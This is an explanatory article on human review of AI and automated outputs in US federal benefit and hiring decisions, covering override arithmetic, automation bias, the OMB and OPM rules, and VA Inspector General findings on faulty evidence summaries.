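# Human oversight of automated government decisions: when staff should override AI output

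## What a reviewer does and when an override helps

Human oversight of automated government decisions consists of the people, powers, time and information an agency uses to try to catch and correct its software's errors. Agencies use software to summarise medical files, score applicants, flag possible fraud and propose decisions. In many of these uses, an official makes the final decision, and agencies present that official as the safeguard against a bad result. The safeguard works only if the official notices errors and changes the right cases.

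The *output* is the summary, score, flag, recommendation or draft decision that the system gives the official. The *reviewer* is the official who checks the output and can accept, change or reject it. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output, and it can be right or wrong. For example, an examiner makes an override by approving a claim that the software marked for denial, or by discarding a machine-written summary and going back to the hospital records.

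### One claim, from application to decision

Social Security disability claims show where software can enter a decision, because several people handle each one. A hypothetical claimant, a warehouse worker who can no longer lift because of a damaged spine, applies to the Social Security Administration (SSA). The SSA receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year, according to the *Phase One Report* (2025) from the National Academy of Social Insurance's task force on AI in these programmes.

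A local SSA field office first checks the nonmedical conditions, such as her work history or income. If she passes, the office sends her case to a state agency, the disability determination service, which makes the medical decision. SSA's *Quick Disability Determination Cases* describes this division of labour. As the field office transfers the case, a predictive model screens it, according to staff instructions in SSA's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024). The model flags claims where approval is very likely and the medical evidence will be easy to obtain, and the state agency handles those first. SSA has used this process nationally since February 2008, according to its *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*. A high score moves a claim up the queue but does not approve it. Suppose the warehouse worker's claim is not flagged and waits its turn.

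A state examiner then gathers her medical records. Software can help request and sort them, and it can summarise what arrives. The National Academy of Social Insurance reports that one person's records can exceed 1,000 pages, and it cites an estimate that half of the evidence repeats reports from earlier visits. Some state examiners use a tool called IMAGEN, which organises the file and highlights key medical evidence. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes SSA's plan to improve IMAGEN with support from a federal modernisation programme. However, the examiner may never open a surgeon's note on page 740 if the tool does not highlight it.

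Next the examiner decides whether the worker meets the legal definition of disability. Software could also recommend an answer or draft the decision, and SSA told the Academy's task force that it might use generative AI to help write determinations. If the examiner denies the claim, the worker can ask the state agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, SSA's Appeals Council and finally a federal court. At the hearing stage another tool, Insight, checks draft decisions against SSA's regulations for weaknesses and inconsistencies.

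Other benefit agencies follow a similar process. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, receives a disability claim, does an initial review, gathers evidence, weighs it, and then decides.

All the SSA tools are *decision support*, meaning that they inform an official, who makes the decision. A *fully automated decision* takes effect without an official looking at the individual case. For example, a program might compare wage records with benefit rolls every night, stop payment to anyone above an earnings limit and post the letter before a clerk has opened the file. The distinction is formally clear but less clear in practice, because an examiner who approves every draft within seconds has officially decided each case while adding almost nothing to the software's answer.

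Software also differs in where its answers come from. A *rules-based system* applies rules that people wrote, such as "refuse if the applicant's savings exceed the limit". A reviewer can check its output by comparing the rule with the law and the savings figure with the bank statement. The model behind Quick Disability Determinations instead bases its scores on historical data from the application forms of millions of people, according to an inventory of AI uses by the Social Security Administration (2024). A score learned from data often has no rule for the reviewer to read, so she has to test it against the evidence in the case.

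*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes the federal policy definition of "high-impact" AI, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, access to services or safety. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* already uses the new term for tools the agency has had for years.

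### How a reviewer can go wrong

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats part of the reviewer's job as a signal detection task, in which she looks for cues that something is wrong among many cases where nothing is. In a benefits office, the cue might be a date on a payslip that doesn't match the date in the summary. She can miss it because the screen doesn't show it, because she has too little time, or because nobody has taught her what to look for.

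*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an output, or to stop looking for problems, because a machine produced it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, connect it with two kinds of mistake:

- An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A caseworker sees no fraud alert on an application and approves it, without noticing that three other applicants gave the same bank account.
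- A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output despite evidence against it. An examiner denies a claim because the summary lists no surgery, although the operation report is in the file in front of her.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs *under-reliance*, which is rejecting correct outputs, with *over-reliance*, which is accepting wrong ones. For example, a clerk who has had trouble with a new tool might dismiss its accurate warning that an applicant already receives the same benefit through another office. Trying to correct one error can cause the other, since staff who are warned not to trust the software may reject its correct outputs along with its wrong ones.

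*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls an override *corrective* if it replaces a wrong output with a right answer, and *detrimental* if it replaces a right output with a wrong answer.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose that the decision is yes or no: grant the benefit or deny it. Reversing a wrong output then always produces the right answer, and reversing a right output always produces a wrong one. Three quantities determine whether review helps:

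- e is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- h is the share of wrong outputs that staff correct.
- f is the share of right outputs that staff spoil.

After review, the remaining errors are the wrong outputs that staff missed, e(1 − h), plus the right outputs that they spoiled, f(1 − e):

error rate after review = e(1 − h) + f(1 − e)

Without review the error rate is simply e. Review therefore reduces errors only if the share of cases that staff spoil, f(1 − e), is smaller than the share that they fix, h·e. Rearranged, the condition is:

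f < h·e / (1 − e)

In a hypothetical example, a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and 100 wrong. Staff correct 60 of the wrong outputs but also change 90 of the right ones to wrong ones. Their review raises the number of errors from 100 to 130, because they missed 40 and introduced 90.

There are nine right outputs for every wrong one, so overriding even a modest share of the right ones introduces many errors. If reviewers correct 60% of the wrong outputs (h), they improve accuracy only if they wrongly override less than about 6.7% of the right ones (f), or fewer than 60 of the 900. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition in a more memorable form: people improve on the system's accuracy only if they make more correct overrides than wrong ones.

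A more accurate system leaves less room for human error. If only 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and staff correct 60% of them, they fix 12 cases. Overall accuracy then improves only if they spoil no more than 11 of the 980 correct outputs, or about 1.1%. Staff can never make more corrective overrides than there are wrong outputs, so if they override twice as many cases as the system gets wrong, at least half of those overrides are mistakes and accuracy cannot improve. For a system with a 10% error rate, this happens once staff override 20% of outputs.

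The most important factor is whether staff can tell good outputs from bad. If reviewers cannot, and override both kinds at the same rate, then h equals f and the condition fails for any system that is right more than half the time. Giving these reviewers more power to override, or urging them to use it, then adds errors.

The formula compares reviewed output with the system's unreviewed output, so it does not show how staff would do without the system. It also fits yes-or-no answers better than summaries or percentage ratings, where a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. For summaries and ratings, h should count only the changes that produce the right answer.

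### When a wrong denial costs more than a wrong grant

So far each error has counted the same, which is hard to defend for a disability claim. The National Academy of Social Insurance points out that benefits from SSA's programmes are often a household's only or main income. A wrongly denied claimant can appeal, but the average processing time at the hearing level was 265 days, according to agency figures reported in the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. A wrong grant spends public money on someone who does not qualify, and the agency may later ask for the money back.

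This example assumes that the system's 100 errors in the 1,000 cases are 70 wrong denials and 30 wrong grants. Two teams review the outputs, and each corrects 50 of the wrong denials and 10 of the wrong grants but changes 90 correct outputs to wrong ones. For the cautious team, 80 of these 90 mistakes are grants to people who do not qualify, while for the strict team, 80 are denials of people who do. The last column gives a wrong denial five times the weight of a wrong grant. All the figures, including the factor of five, are illustrative.

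| | Wrong denials | Wrong grants | Total errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 70 | 30 | 100 | 380 |
| After review by the cautious team | 30 | 100 | 130 | 250 |
| After review by the strict team | 100 | 30 | 130 | 530 |

Both teams have the same h and the same f, and both make the agency less accurate. But the cautious team cuts the weighted error total by about a third, while the strict team raises it by about two-fifths. The cautious team's review is worth having if a wrong denial counts for more than 1.75 wrong grants, whereas the strict team's review does harm whatever weight a wrong denial is given.

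Schoeffer and colleagues show how to replace plain accuracy with a weighted score, such as one that penalizes following a wrong recommendation more than overriding a right one. That score would not distinguish these two teams, which follow and override equally well, so an agency has to record the direction of each error.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single case. If a wrong denial is c times as harmful as a wrong grant, reversing a proposed denial lowers the expected harm whenever the chance that the denial is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + c). With c at five, that is one chance in six. Reversing a proposed grant would require a chance of more than five in six that the grant is wrong. An examiner cannot simply adopt these thresholds, because she has to apply the legal test for disability however harmful a mistake would be. But an agency can use them to allocate reviewers' time, for instance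 by requiring a second review of every proposed denial and only a sample of proposed grants. The value of c is a policy judgment that calculation cannot settle.

### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The override rate, the share of outputs that staff change, is easy to collect because the software can log every change. But a low rate is not reliable evidence of rubber-stamping or of a good system, nor is a high rate reliable evidence of vigilance.

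In the first worked example, staff overrode 150 of 1,000 outputs, a rate of 15%. The same rate could have led to very different numbers of errors. If staff had corrected all 100 wrong outputs and spoiled 50 right ones, 50 errors would have remained. If they had picked the 150 cases at random, they would probably have corrected about 15 and spoiled about 135, leaving about 220 errors. If they had overridden only right outputs, there would have been 250 errors.

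Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten decisions in which the system is right in seven and the reviewer overrides three. Depending on which three, the final decisions are 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% accurate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar calculation for a system that is right two-thirds of the time and that people follow two-thirds of the time. Final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%. The range of possible results is at its widest when the two rates match like this, though an agency might take the match as a sign of well-judged trust.

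A very low override rate is just as hard to interpret. If staff override 1% of outputs, the system may be wrong in only 1% of cases and staff may have caught every error, or it may be wrong in 10% of cases and staff have missed at least nine-tenths of the errors. A change in the rate is also ambiguous. If it falls after a software update, the outputs may have improved or the reviewers may be more tired.

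The law offers little help with the interpretation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) observes that policies consistently reject rubber-stamping but set no standard for judging whether a given form of oversight is meaningful. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes examining correction rates together with the reasons for rejecting outputs, the time staff spend and qualitative case reviews. Time records can expose the worst failures, since a reviewer who confirms a summary of a 1,000-page file after two minutes has not read the file. But time records cannot show that a slower reviewer reached the right answer.

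Appeals are also an imperfect check. According to the same work, people may not object because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences. Someone who receives a benefit by mistake also has little reason to appeal, so appeals reveal far more about wrong denials than about wrong grants.

To estimate h and f, an agency needs conclusions that don't rely on the system's output. It can get them through an *independent review*, in which experienced staff read the underlying evidence for a sample of cases and reach their own conclusions. The sample has to include outputs that reviewers accepted, because those contain the errors they missed. It also has to be large enough, because an agency that audits only ten files could easily mistake luck for skill. In the ten-case example, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who overrides three cases at random has an 18.3% chance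 of beating the system.

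## The federal rules on human review and training

The main federal rules on reviewing AI output come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on 3 April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). In it, Vought tells agencies to adopt AI faster and sets minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. Those safeguards include the duties to train and support reviewers, so whether the duties apply to a given use depends on how the agency classifies that use.

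### Which uses count as high-impact

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of the interests OMB lists. These include civil rights, privacy, employment, access to government services, and health and safety.

A denied disability claim clearly meets the second condition, but the first is harder to apply. If a program recommends denial and the examiner simply signs, the program's output is a principal basis for the decision. If the program only sorts the medical records by date, its output probably is not a principal basis, even though the examiner relies on it.

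According to Vought, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the label just by having an official at the end of the process. However, a footnote says that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the result, and agencies have relied heavily on this distinction.

OMB also lists 15 categories in which it presumes such uses are high-impact. These include decisions on federal benefits, checks on continued eligibility, fraud detection in government services, immigration risk assessments, medical diagnosis and most personnel decisions. An agency can rebut the presumption if an "appropriate agency official" explains in writing why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who oversees its use of AI. The agency must then publish a summary of that determination and the reasons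 for it.

The memorandum does not cover some automated decisions, because its definition of AI excludes rules-based systems. Its safeguards would not apply to the hypothetical program that checks wage records overnight and stops benefit payments. Written rules are easier to check, which is some reason to treat these systems differently. But a rule may misstate the law, or a wage record may belong to someone else, and in a fully automated process nobody has the chance to notice the error.

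### The duties that concern reviewers

For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback. Testing and monitoring can show reviewers where the system tends to fail. Four other requirements affect reviewers more directly.

- **Training.** Agencies must give operators sufficient and periodic training, and assess them, so that they can interpret the output and act on it. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it. A general course on chatbots would not be enough for an examiner whose software summarises medical files. She might need to know, for example, that it often misses handwritten notes. OMB lets each agency decide how often to train and sets no minimum hours or passing score.
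- **Human oversight.** Oversight must be "suitable" for a high-impact use. OMB does not define the word, and it sets no minimum time per case. An agency could assign a reviewer to every decision and still give her too little time to read the file.
- **A fail-safe.** Where practicable and consistent with existing practice, the system needs a mechanism that minimises the risk of significant harm. In a benefits office, this could be a rule that payments continue until an official has confirmed a fraud flag.
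- **Human review on appeal.** People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies can adapt an existing process, such as the appeals that SSA already offers disability claimants. OMB does not specify what the second official must examine, so that official could end up reading the same faulty summary as the first.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

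M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), which the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. M-24-10 used two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", where M-25-21 has one. The definitions of both earlier categories already included the principal-basis test. M-25-21 kept most of the safeguards but changed several that affect reviewers and the people they make decisions about.

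| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Periodic and specific to the system; must address problems such as automation bias | Periodic and specific to the system; no mention of automation bias |
| When the presumption applies | The AI controls or significantly influences a listed decision | The AI is a principal basis for a listed decision |
| Who can rebut the presumption | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
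| Notice of an adverse decision that used AI | Required for rights-impacting uses | Not required |
| Option to have a human decide instead | Required for rights-impacting uses, where practicable | Not required |

The loss of notice also weakens the right to appeal. A claimant who doesn't know that software summarised her file can still challenge a denial, but she is unlikely to ask whether the summary left out her surgery.

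The presumption has also changed. A summary can significantly influence an examiner without being a principal basis for her decision. In 2024, OMB would have presumed that a tool that writes such summaries was risky unless the chief AI officer showed otherwise. Under the current wording, the agency can argue that the presumption does not apply.

### Pilots, waivers and the April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the safeguards for their high-impact uses or stop using the systems, and it allowed two exceptions.

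The first is for pilots, which are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them, and people can opt in or out where possible. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. OMB does not specify a maximum length or number of cases for a pilot.

The second is a waiver, which lets a chief AI officer set aside a particular safeguard if it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must make this decision personally, base it on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The two memoranda state the grounds for a waiver in the same words, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the current standard as more permissive than the Biden administration's. The exemption for pilots more clearly loosens the earlier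 rules.

### What agencies reported

Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in their 2025 inventories and labelled 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The VA accounted for 215 of the 445.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the entries for high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards in the 2025 inventories. Agencies began publishing these inventories in January 2026, so the figure does not show whether they complied after the deadline. Some agencies may also have had safeguards that they failed to report.

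Reporters at FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by April. The answers in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* varied widely:

- The VA filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which made them exempt.
- The Department of Labor reported that it had every safeguard in place. Its inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.
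- NASA also had one high-impact use and said that the right guardrails were in place, although its own inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review.
- The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses.
- The Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact.
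- The departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security had not published updated inventories.

FedScoop does not report separately how many agencies had trained their reviewers. Even a complete set of compliance fields would not show whether those reviewers could recognise a wrong output.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop identified one, at the Department of Energy, which waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the department had already classified the tool as not high-impact. Langevin found that the Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders expected to need no waivers, while Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any.

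The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes that reduced the department's obligations or the information available to the public. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although the department said it had been operational since September 2025. The department did upgrade one tool, used in airport security screening, to high-impact.

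ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool that it had labelled high-impact. A month later, the government's human resources agency advised that such tools usually do not need the label.

### Résumé screening under the OPM memorandum

That agency is the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), whose director issued the advice on 27 August 2026. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) argues that agencies may be making hiring slower and worse by using too little AI. The memorandum gives OPM's interpretation of M-25-21, and M-25-21 takes precedence if the two conflict.

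OPM accepts that OMB presumes résumé screening to be high-impact, but considers the presumption rebuttable if an official independently reviews the evidence and uses it to justify the decision. OPM reasons that the decision is then based on the official's own review, not on the AI output.

Suppose an agency advertises for a budget analyst and requires a year of experience managing public funds. A tool reads 400 applications and marks each as qualified or unqualified, with a short explanation. It marks one applicant as unqualified. She spent two years controlling an army battalion's supply account, but her résumé never uses the word "budget".

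One official opens the full application, compares the applicant's duties with the requirement and finds the supply account on the second page. He records that she qualifies and cites the passage. He bases the decision on his own reading of the file. The same would be true if he had read another file just as carefully and agreed with the tool, because independent review does not require an override.

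A second official reads only the tool's explanation, finds it reasonable, and copies its wording into the file. He has formally made the decision but has only approved the tool's output. Kupor states that where officials do this in practice, the output is a principal basis for the decision despite the nominal review, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

OPM calls its test "functional, not formal". The official should consider the whole application package and be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone. The tool has to identify the documents its output is based on, and the official must have access to them. The agency also has to check accuracy through sampling, especially for decisions that would remove an applicant. If the tool recommends rejecting people, the file must contain the official's independent conclusion and cite the application material that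 supports it. If the tool produces scores that nobody can trace to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, OPM advises treating it as high-impact even if an official certifies every score.

This account of human review is more demanding than anything in M-25-21, but it leaves two problems. First, an agency classifies a use as a whole, while independent review happens one case at a time. If nine officials read the applications and a tenth ratifies every output, OPM gives no threshold for classifying the use. Second, OMB's phrase "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one. An official who reads the résumé after seeing the label "unqualified" may rely on both the résumé and the label. OPM's approach assumes that reading the résumé displaces the label's influence, which may not be true.

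Full review also takes time. At ten minutes each, 400 applications take about 67 hours to review. Checking only the tool's explanation, at one minute each, takes less than seven hours. These figures are illustrative, and a tool that points to the right page could make a full review faster. But most of the time saved in this example comes from not reading the applications, and that shortcut would make the use high-impact. Meanwhile, OPM is pressing agencies to cut the average time to hire to 80 days.

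A new pilot will raise the same issue. The government plans to use AI agents to interview applicants to its Tech Force, a programme that recruits technologists for two-year posts, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. The software will record and summarise the interviews for hiring managers. On OPM's reasoning, managers supply the basis for a decision if they go through the full interview and justify the decision from it, but not if they just read the summary and follow it.

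### The incentive to avoid the label

An agency that labels a use of AI high-impact must carry out the full set of safeguards. An agency can avoid all of them by documenting its conclusion that the AI output is not a principal basis for the decision. A waiver removes only the safeguards it names, and the chief AI officer must personally approve it every year. Unsurprisingly, agencies have relied on such conclusions far more than on waivers.

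Agencies presumed that 110 uses in OMB's consolidated inventory were high-impact but then determined that they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one for every four uses that kept the label. Brookings matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their high-risk status, more than half of them because the agency said the output was not a principal basis. Another 175 kept an equivalent label.

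Some of these decisions may well be right. According to FedScoop, Homeland Security argued that ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, was not high-impact because it only produced standardised address data. That argument is reasonable if officers use an address only to correct a record. It is weaker if the address determines whose home they visit, because the output then has a much larger role in the action.

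Agencies may also have been too cautious. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said they were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, according to Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026). Gabe Menchaca, a former OMB official now at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told the same outlet that agencies tend to wait for OPM's permission when they are already free to experiment. Clear guidance could help them stop applying heavy procedures to a tool that only drafts job advertisements.

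Applicant screening is a harder case. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he called applicant evaluation the most striking example.

OPM's interpretation also has a perverse effect on training. An agency must train officials on a system if they merely ratify its outputs, because that use is high-impact, but it has no such duty if they are the main protection against the system's errors. It must still check the tool's accuracy and follow federal hiring law, but it doesn't have to show that the reviewers can catch the tool's errors, even though the exemption depends on their doing so.

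### How an agency could show that review is independent

A signature proves only that an official approved the result. A written rationale is better evidence, but a language model can write one that cites the right pages, and an official could paste it into the file without opening the application.

The agency could use system logs to find the clearest failures, such as an official who rejected 60 applicants in an hour and opened only three résumés. It could also ask officials to record their own conclusions before they see the software's recommendation. The recommendation would then be less likely to influence them, but this would not work for a summary that officials use to start reviewing the file.

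The strongest evidence would come from a test in which one group of officials decides old applications with the tool's output and a similar group decides them without it. The agency could use 200 applications, establish the correct answers through careful review, and include 40 qualified applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects. Suppose the group without the output wrongly rejects four of the 40, while the group with it rejects 30. The officials who used the tool would then have corrected only a quarter of its wrong rejections, and the agency could hardly claim that they would have reached the same results from the source documents.

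The test should also include correct outputs, and the agency would need to repeat it on a sample of live cases, especially rejections that officials accepted.

Kupor requires sampling to establish the tool's accuracy but does not require agencies to test the officials this way. OPM's model form commits an agency to revisit its determination if audits show that the review controls are not working. But the form is optional, and an agency that never audits its reviewers will not find out that the controls are failing.

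### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who also criticised oversight policies for lacking a standard for meaningful review, makes a more basic objection. In the 2022 version of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examines 41 policies and argues that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. He argues that the promise of human oversight then does further harm by making flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a questionable system, point to the official who has the last word and blame that official when something goes wrong.

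Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency could deploy the system.

OPM's standard addresses part of this criticism. A human signature is not enough under the standard, which describes what an official has to do for the review to count. If the official only rubber-stamps the output, the agency must apply the safeguards. Many of the policies that Green criticises include none of these provisions.

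But the standard is vulnerable to Green's main argument. OPM describes the review officials should carry out and lets an agency use a documented workflow as grounds for an exemption, but it does not ask for evidence that officials can resist a wrong recommendation. If they cannot, the agency will have removed the tool's safeguards because of a human check that does not work, which is very close to the false reassurance Green warns about.

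His argument does not show that independent review is impossible. Checking a two-page résumé against a clear requirement is much easier than judging whether a risk score is right. A test with known errors could show that review works for the first task and fails for the second. An agency should therefore have to pass such a test before it claims the exemption.

### The rules in the European Union and Canada

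The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight, but more of its requirements concern the system's design. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can understand their limits, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. It also mentions automation bias, which OMB dropped from its training requirement. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

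These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act also exempts a system on its high-risk list if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence the decision. This exemption is harder to qualify for than the one allowed by OPM's reading of the principal-basis test, since a résumé summary could materially influence an official who also reads the résumé. A listed system that profiles people never qualifies.

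Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that assists or replaces an official, including rules-based systems. Departments assign each system one of four impact levels based on its likely effects on people and how long those effects last. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision and staff must complete training on the system. An official's careful review therefore does not remove the training requirement, whereas it can under OPM's interpretation of the American rules.

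## Veterans' disability claims: summaries that left out evidence

Officials can't independently review evidence they haven't found. At VA, software collects medical evidence for some disability claims and lists it on a summary sheet for the employee who decides the claim. In 2023 VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reported that nearly half of the sheets it checked were wrong or incomplete. In 2026 the office reviewed a different VA system, which grants benefits to survivors without any employee looking at the case.

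### How VA rates a claim

VA pays monthly compensation to veterans whose injuries or illnesses began or got worse during military service. The amount generally depends on a disability rating, which runs from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The rating represents the average loss of earning capacity from a disability of that severity, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (2026) by Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

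Traditionally, one employee gathers the evidence and a second, here called the processor, compares it with VA's rating schedule and decides the claim. In December 2021 VA began to automate the first job for veterans who already had a rating for hypertension (high blood pressure) and wanted a higher one. VA chose hypertension because its rating criteria are objective. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) describes the process:

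1. The software searched the veteran's VA treatment records and, from January 2022, the documents in her claims folder.
2. It extracted blood pressure readings and the names of drugs that might treat hypertension.
3. It listed them on a summary sheet and added the sheet to the claims folder.
4. The processor used the sheet and any other relevant evidence to choose the rating.

The sheet included a warning that the software did not check every source of medical information and that the processor had to check the others by hand.

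The Inspector General calls this software a "rules-based search engine", while VA says the software used text recognition to read scanned pages and language models to extract information. Both descriptions could be accurate if machine-learning models read the text and written rules determined what went on the sheet. VA's current tool, Automated Decision Support, uses machine learning, according to the inventory entry quoted in Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*.

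### What the Inspector General found in 2023

The inspectors drew two random samples from the 183 hypertension claims that VA completed this way between December 2021 and September 2022.

| | December 2021 to May 2022 | June to September 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims completed | 97 | 86 | 183 |
| Claims sampled | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Deficient summary sheets | 11 (37%) | 17 (57%) | 28 (47%) |
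| Inaccurate decisions | 8 (27%) | 8 (27%) | 16 (27%) |

The inspectors added the second sample after VA told them it had changed the software. The number of deficient sheets rose from 11 to 17. With only 30 claims in each sample, that rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the changes helped.

The 16 inaccurate decisions gave veterans the wrong rating or wrongly denied them an increase. The inspectors mainly blamed VA's instructions to processors rather than the summary sheets. In December 2021 a leader of the automation office wrote in an email that a single blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim, if it fitted the other evidence and the veteran was not in distress at the time. But VA's manual called for three readings in a medical examination for this type of claim. Processors told the inspectors that they would decide the same claim differently depending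 on whether it was in the automation project.

VA's lawyers considered it low-risk to rely on a single blood pressure reading because the law does not prohibit it. VA's health service then concluded in a medical opinion that one reading was not enough, since many things affect blood pressure. VA settled on three readings, reviewed 35 automated cases that processors had decided using only one, and found that 27 needed correction.

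The 27% error rate doesn't measure how often a bad summary misled a processor. The inspectors do not report how many of the 16 inaccurate decisions involved a deficient sheet. Since only 16 decisions were inaccurate, at least 12 of the 28 deficient sheets preceded accurate ones. In those cases, the processor may have found the right evidence elsewhere, or the fault may not have affected the rating. The inspectors also had no comparison sample of traditional claims, so their review cannot show whether processors did worse with the software than without it.

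### How each fault could mislead a processor

A processor rating hypertension must identify the veteran's "predominant" blood pressure, the most common or prevailing reading. Any fault that changes which readings the processor sees, or how many, can change that finding.

For example, the software failed to recognise duplicates. If a veteran had one high reading and two lower ones, and the high reading appeared in three copies of the same record, the sheet would list three high readings and two lower ones. A processor who counted the entries would conclude that most of the readings were high, although the veteran had only one high reading.

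The software also listed false evidence. On one sheet, it dated a blood pressure reading to 1 January 1902, although the veteran was born in 1959. It also listed several of his oxygen levels as blood pressure readings. A processor who accepted those entries would be using irrelevant measurements to rate his hypertension.

In another case, a veteran had three readings from the same day, but the software left one off the sheet. One of the two it included was high enough for an increase, and the processor appears to have relied on those two and raised the rating. The omitted reading, which was in the veteran's VA treatment records, was too low for an increase. Because only one of the three readings qualified, the evidence did not support the higher rating.

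The software could not search the Joint Longitudinal Viewer, an application that lets staff read health records from VA, the Department of Defense and private providers. If a private doctor had recorded a veteran's highest readings, the sheet could make her condition look milder than it was.

Even a correct blood pressure reading could mislead if the sheet gave no context. Blood pressure can rise during an emergency or after an operation, but a rating has to reflect the veteran's usual condition. A processor who saw only the number and date could mistake a temporary rise for a chronic problem.

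### Why missing evidence is harder to catch

Anyone who compares the 1902 date with the veteran's date of birth can see that something is wrong. The sheet that left out the third reading had no visible error. Both listed readings were real, and the processor could have checked each against the records without discovering the third. To find it, she had to search for evidence she had no particular reason to think existed.

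The sheet warned processors to check the sources that the software did not search, but that warning might not have helped either. The third reading was in VA treatment records, which the software was designed to search.

This also limits how much time a summary can save. Suppose a full search of a veteran's file takes 60 minutes, while reading the summary and checking its entries against the original pages takes 15. A processor who only checks the entries saves 45 minutes and can catch misreadings, but she will rarely find evidence the summary left out. If she also does the full search, she spends up to 75 minutes, 15 more than without the summary. The summary could shorten that search by showing her where to start, but she can save most of the 45 minutes only if she trusts that the software found everything.

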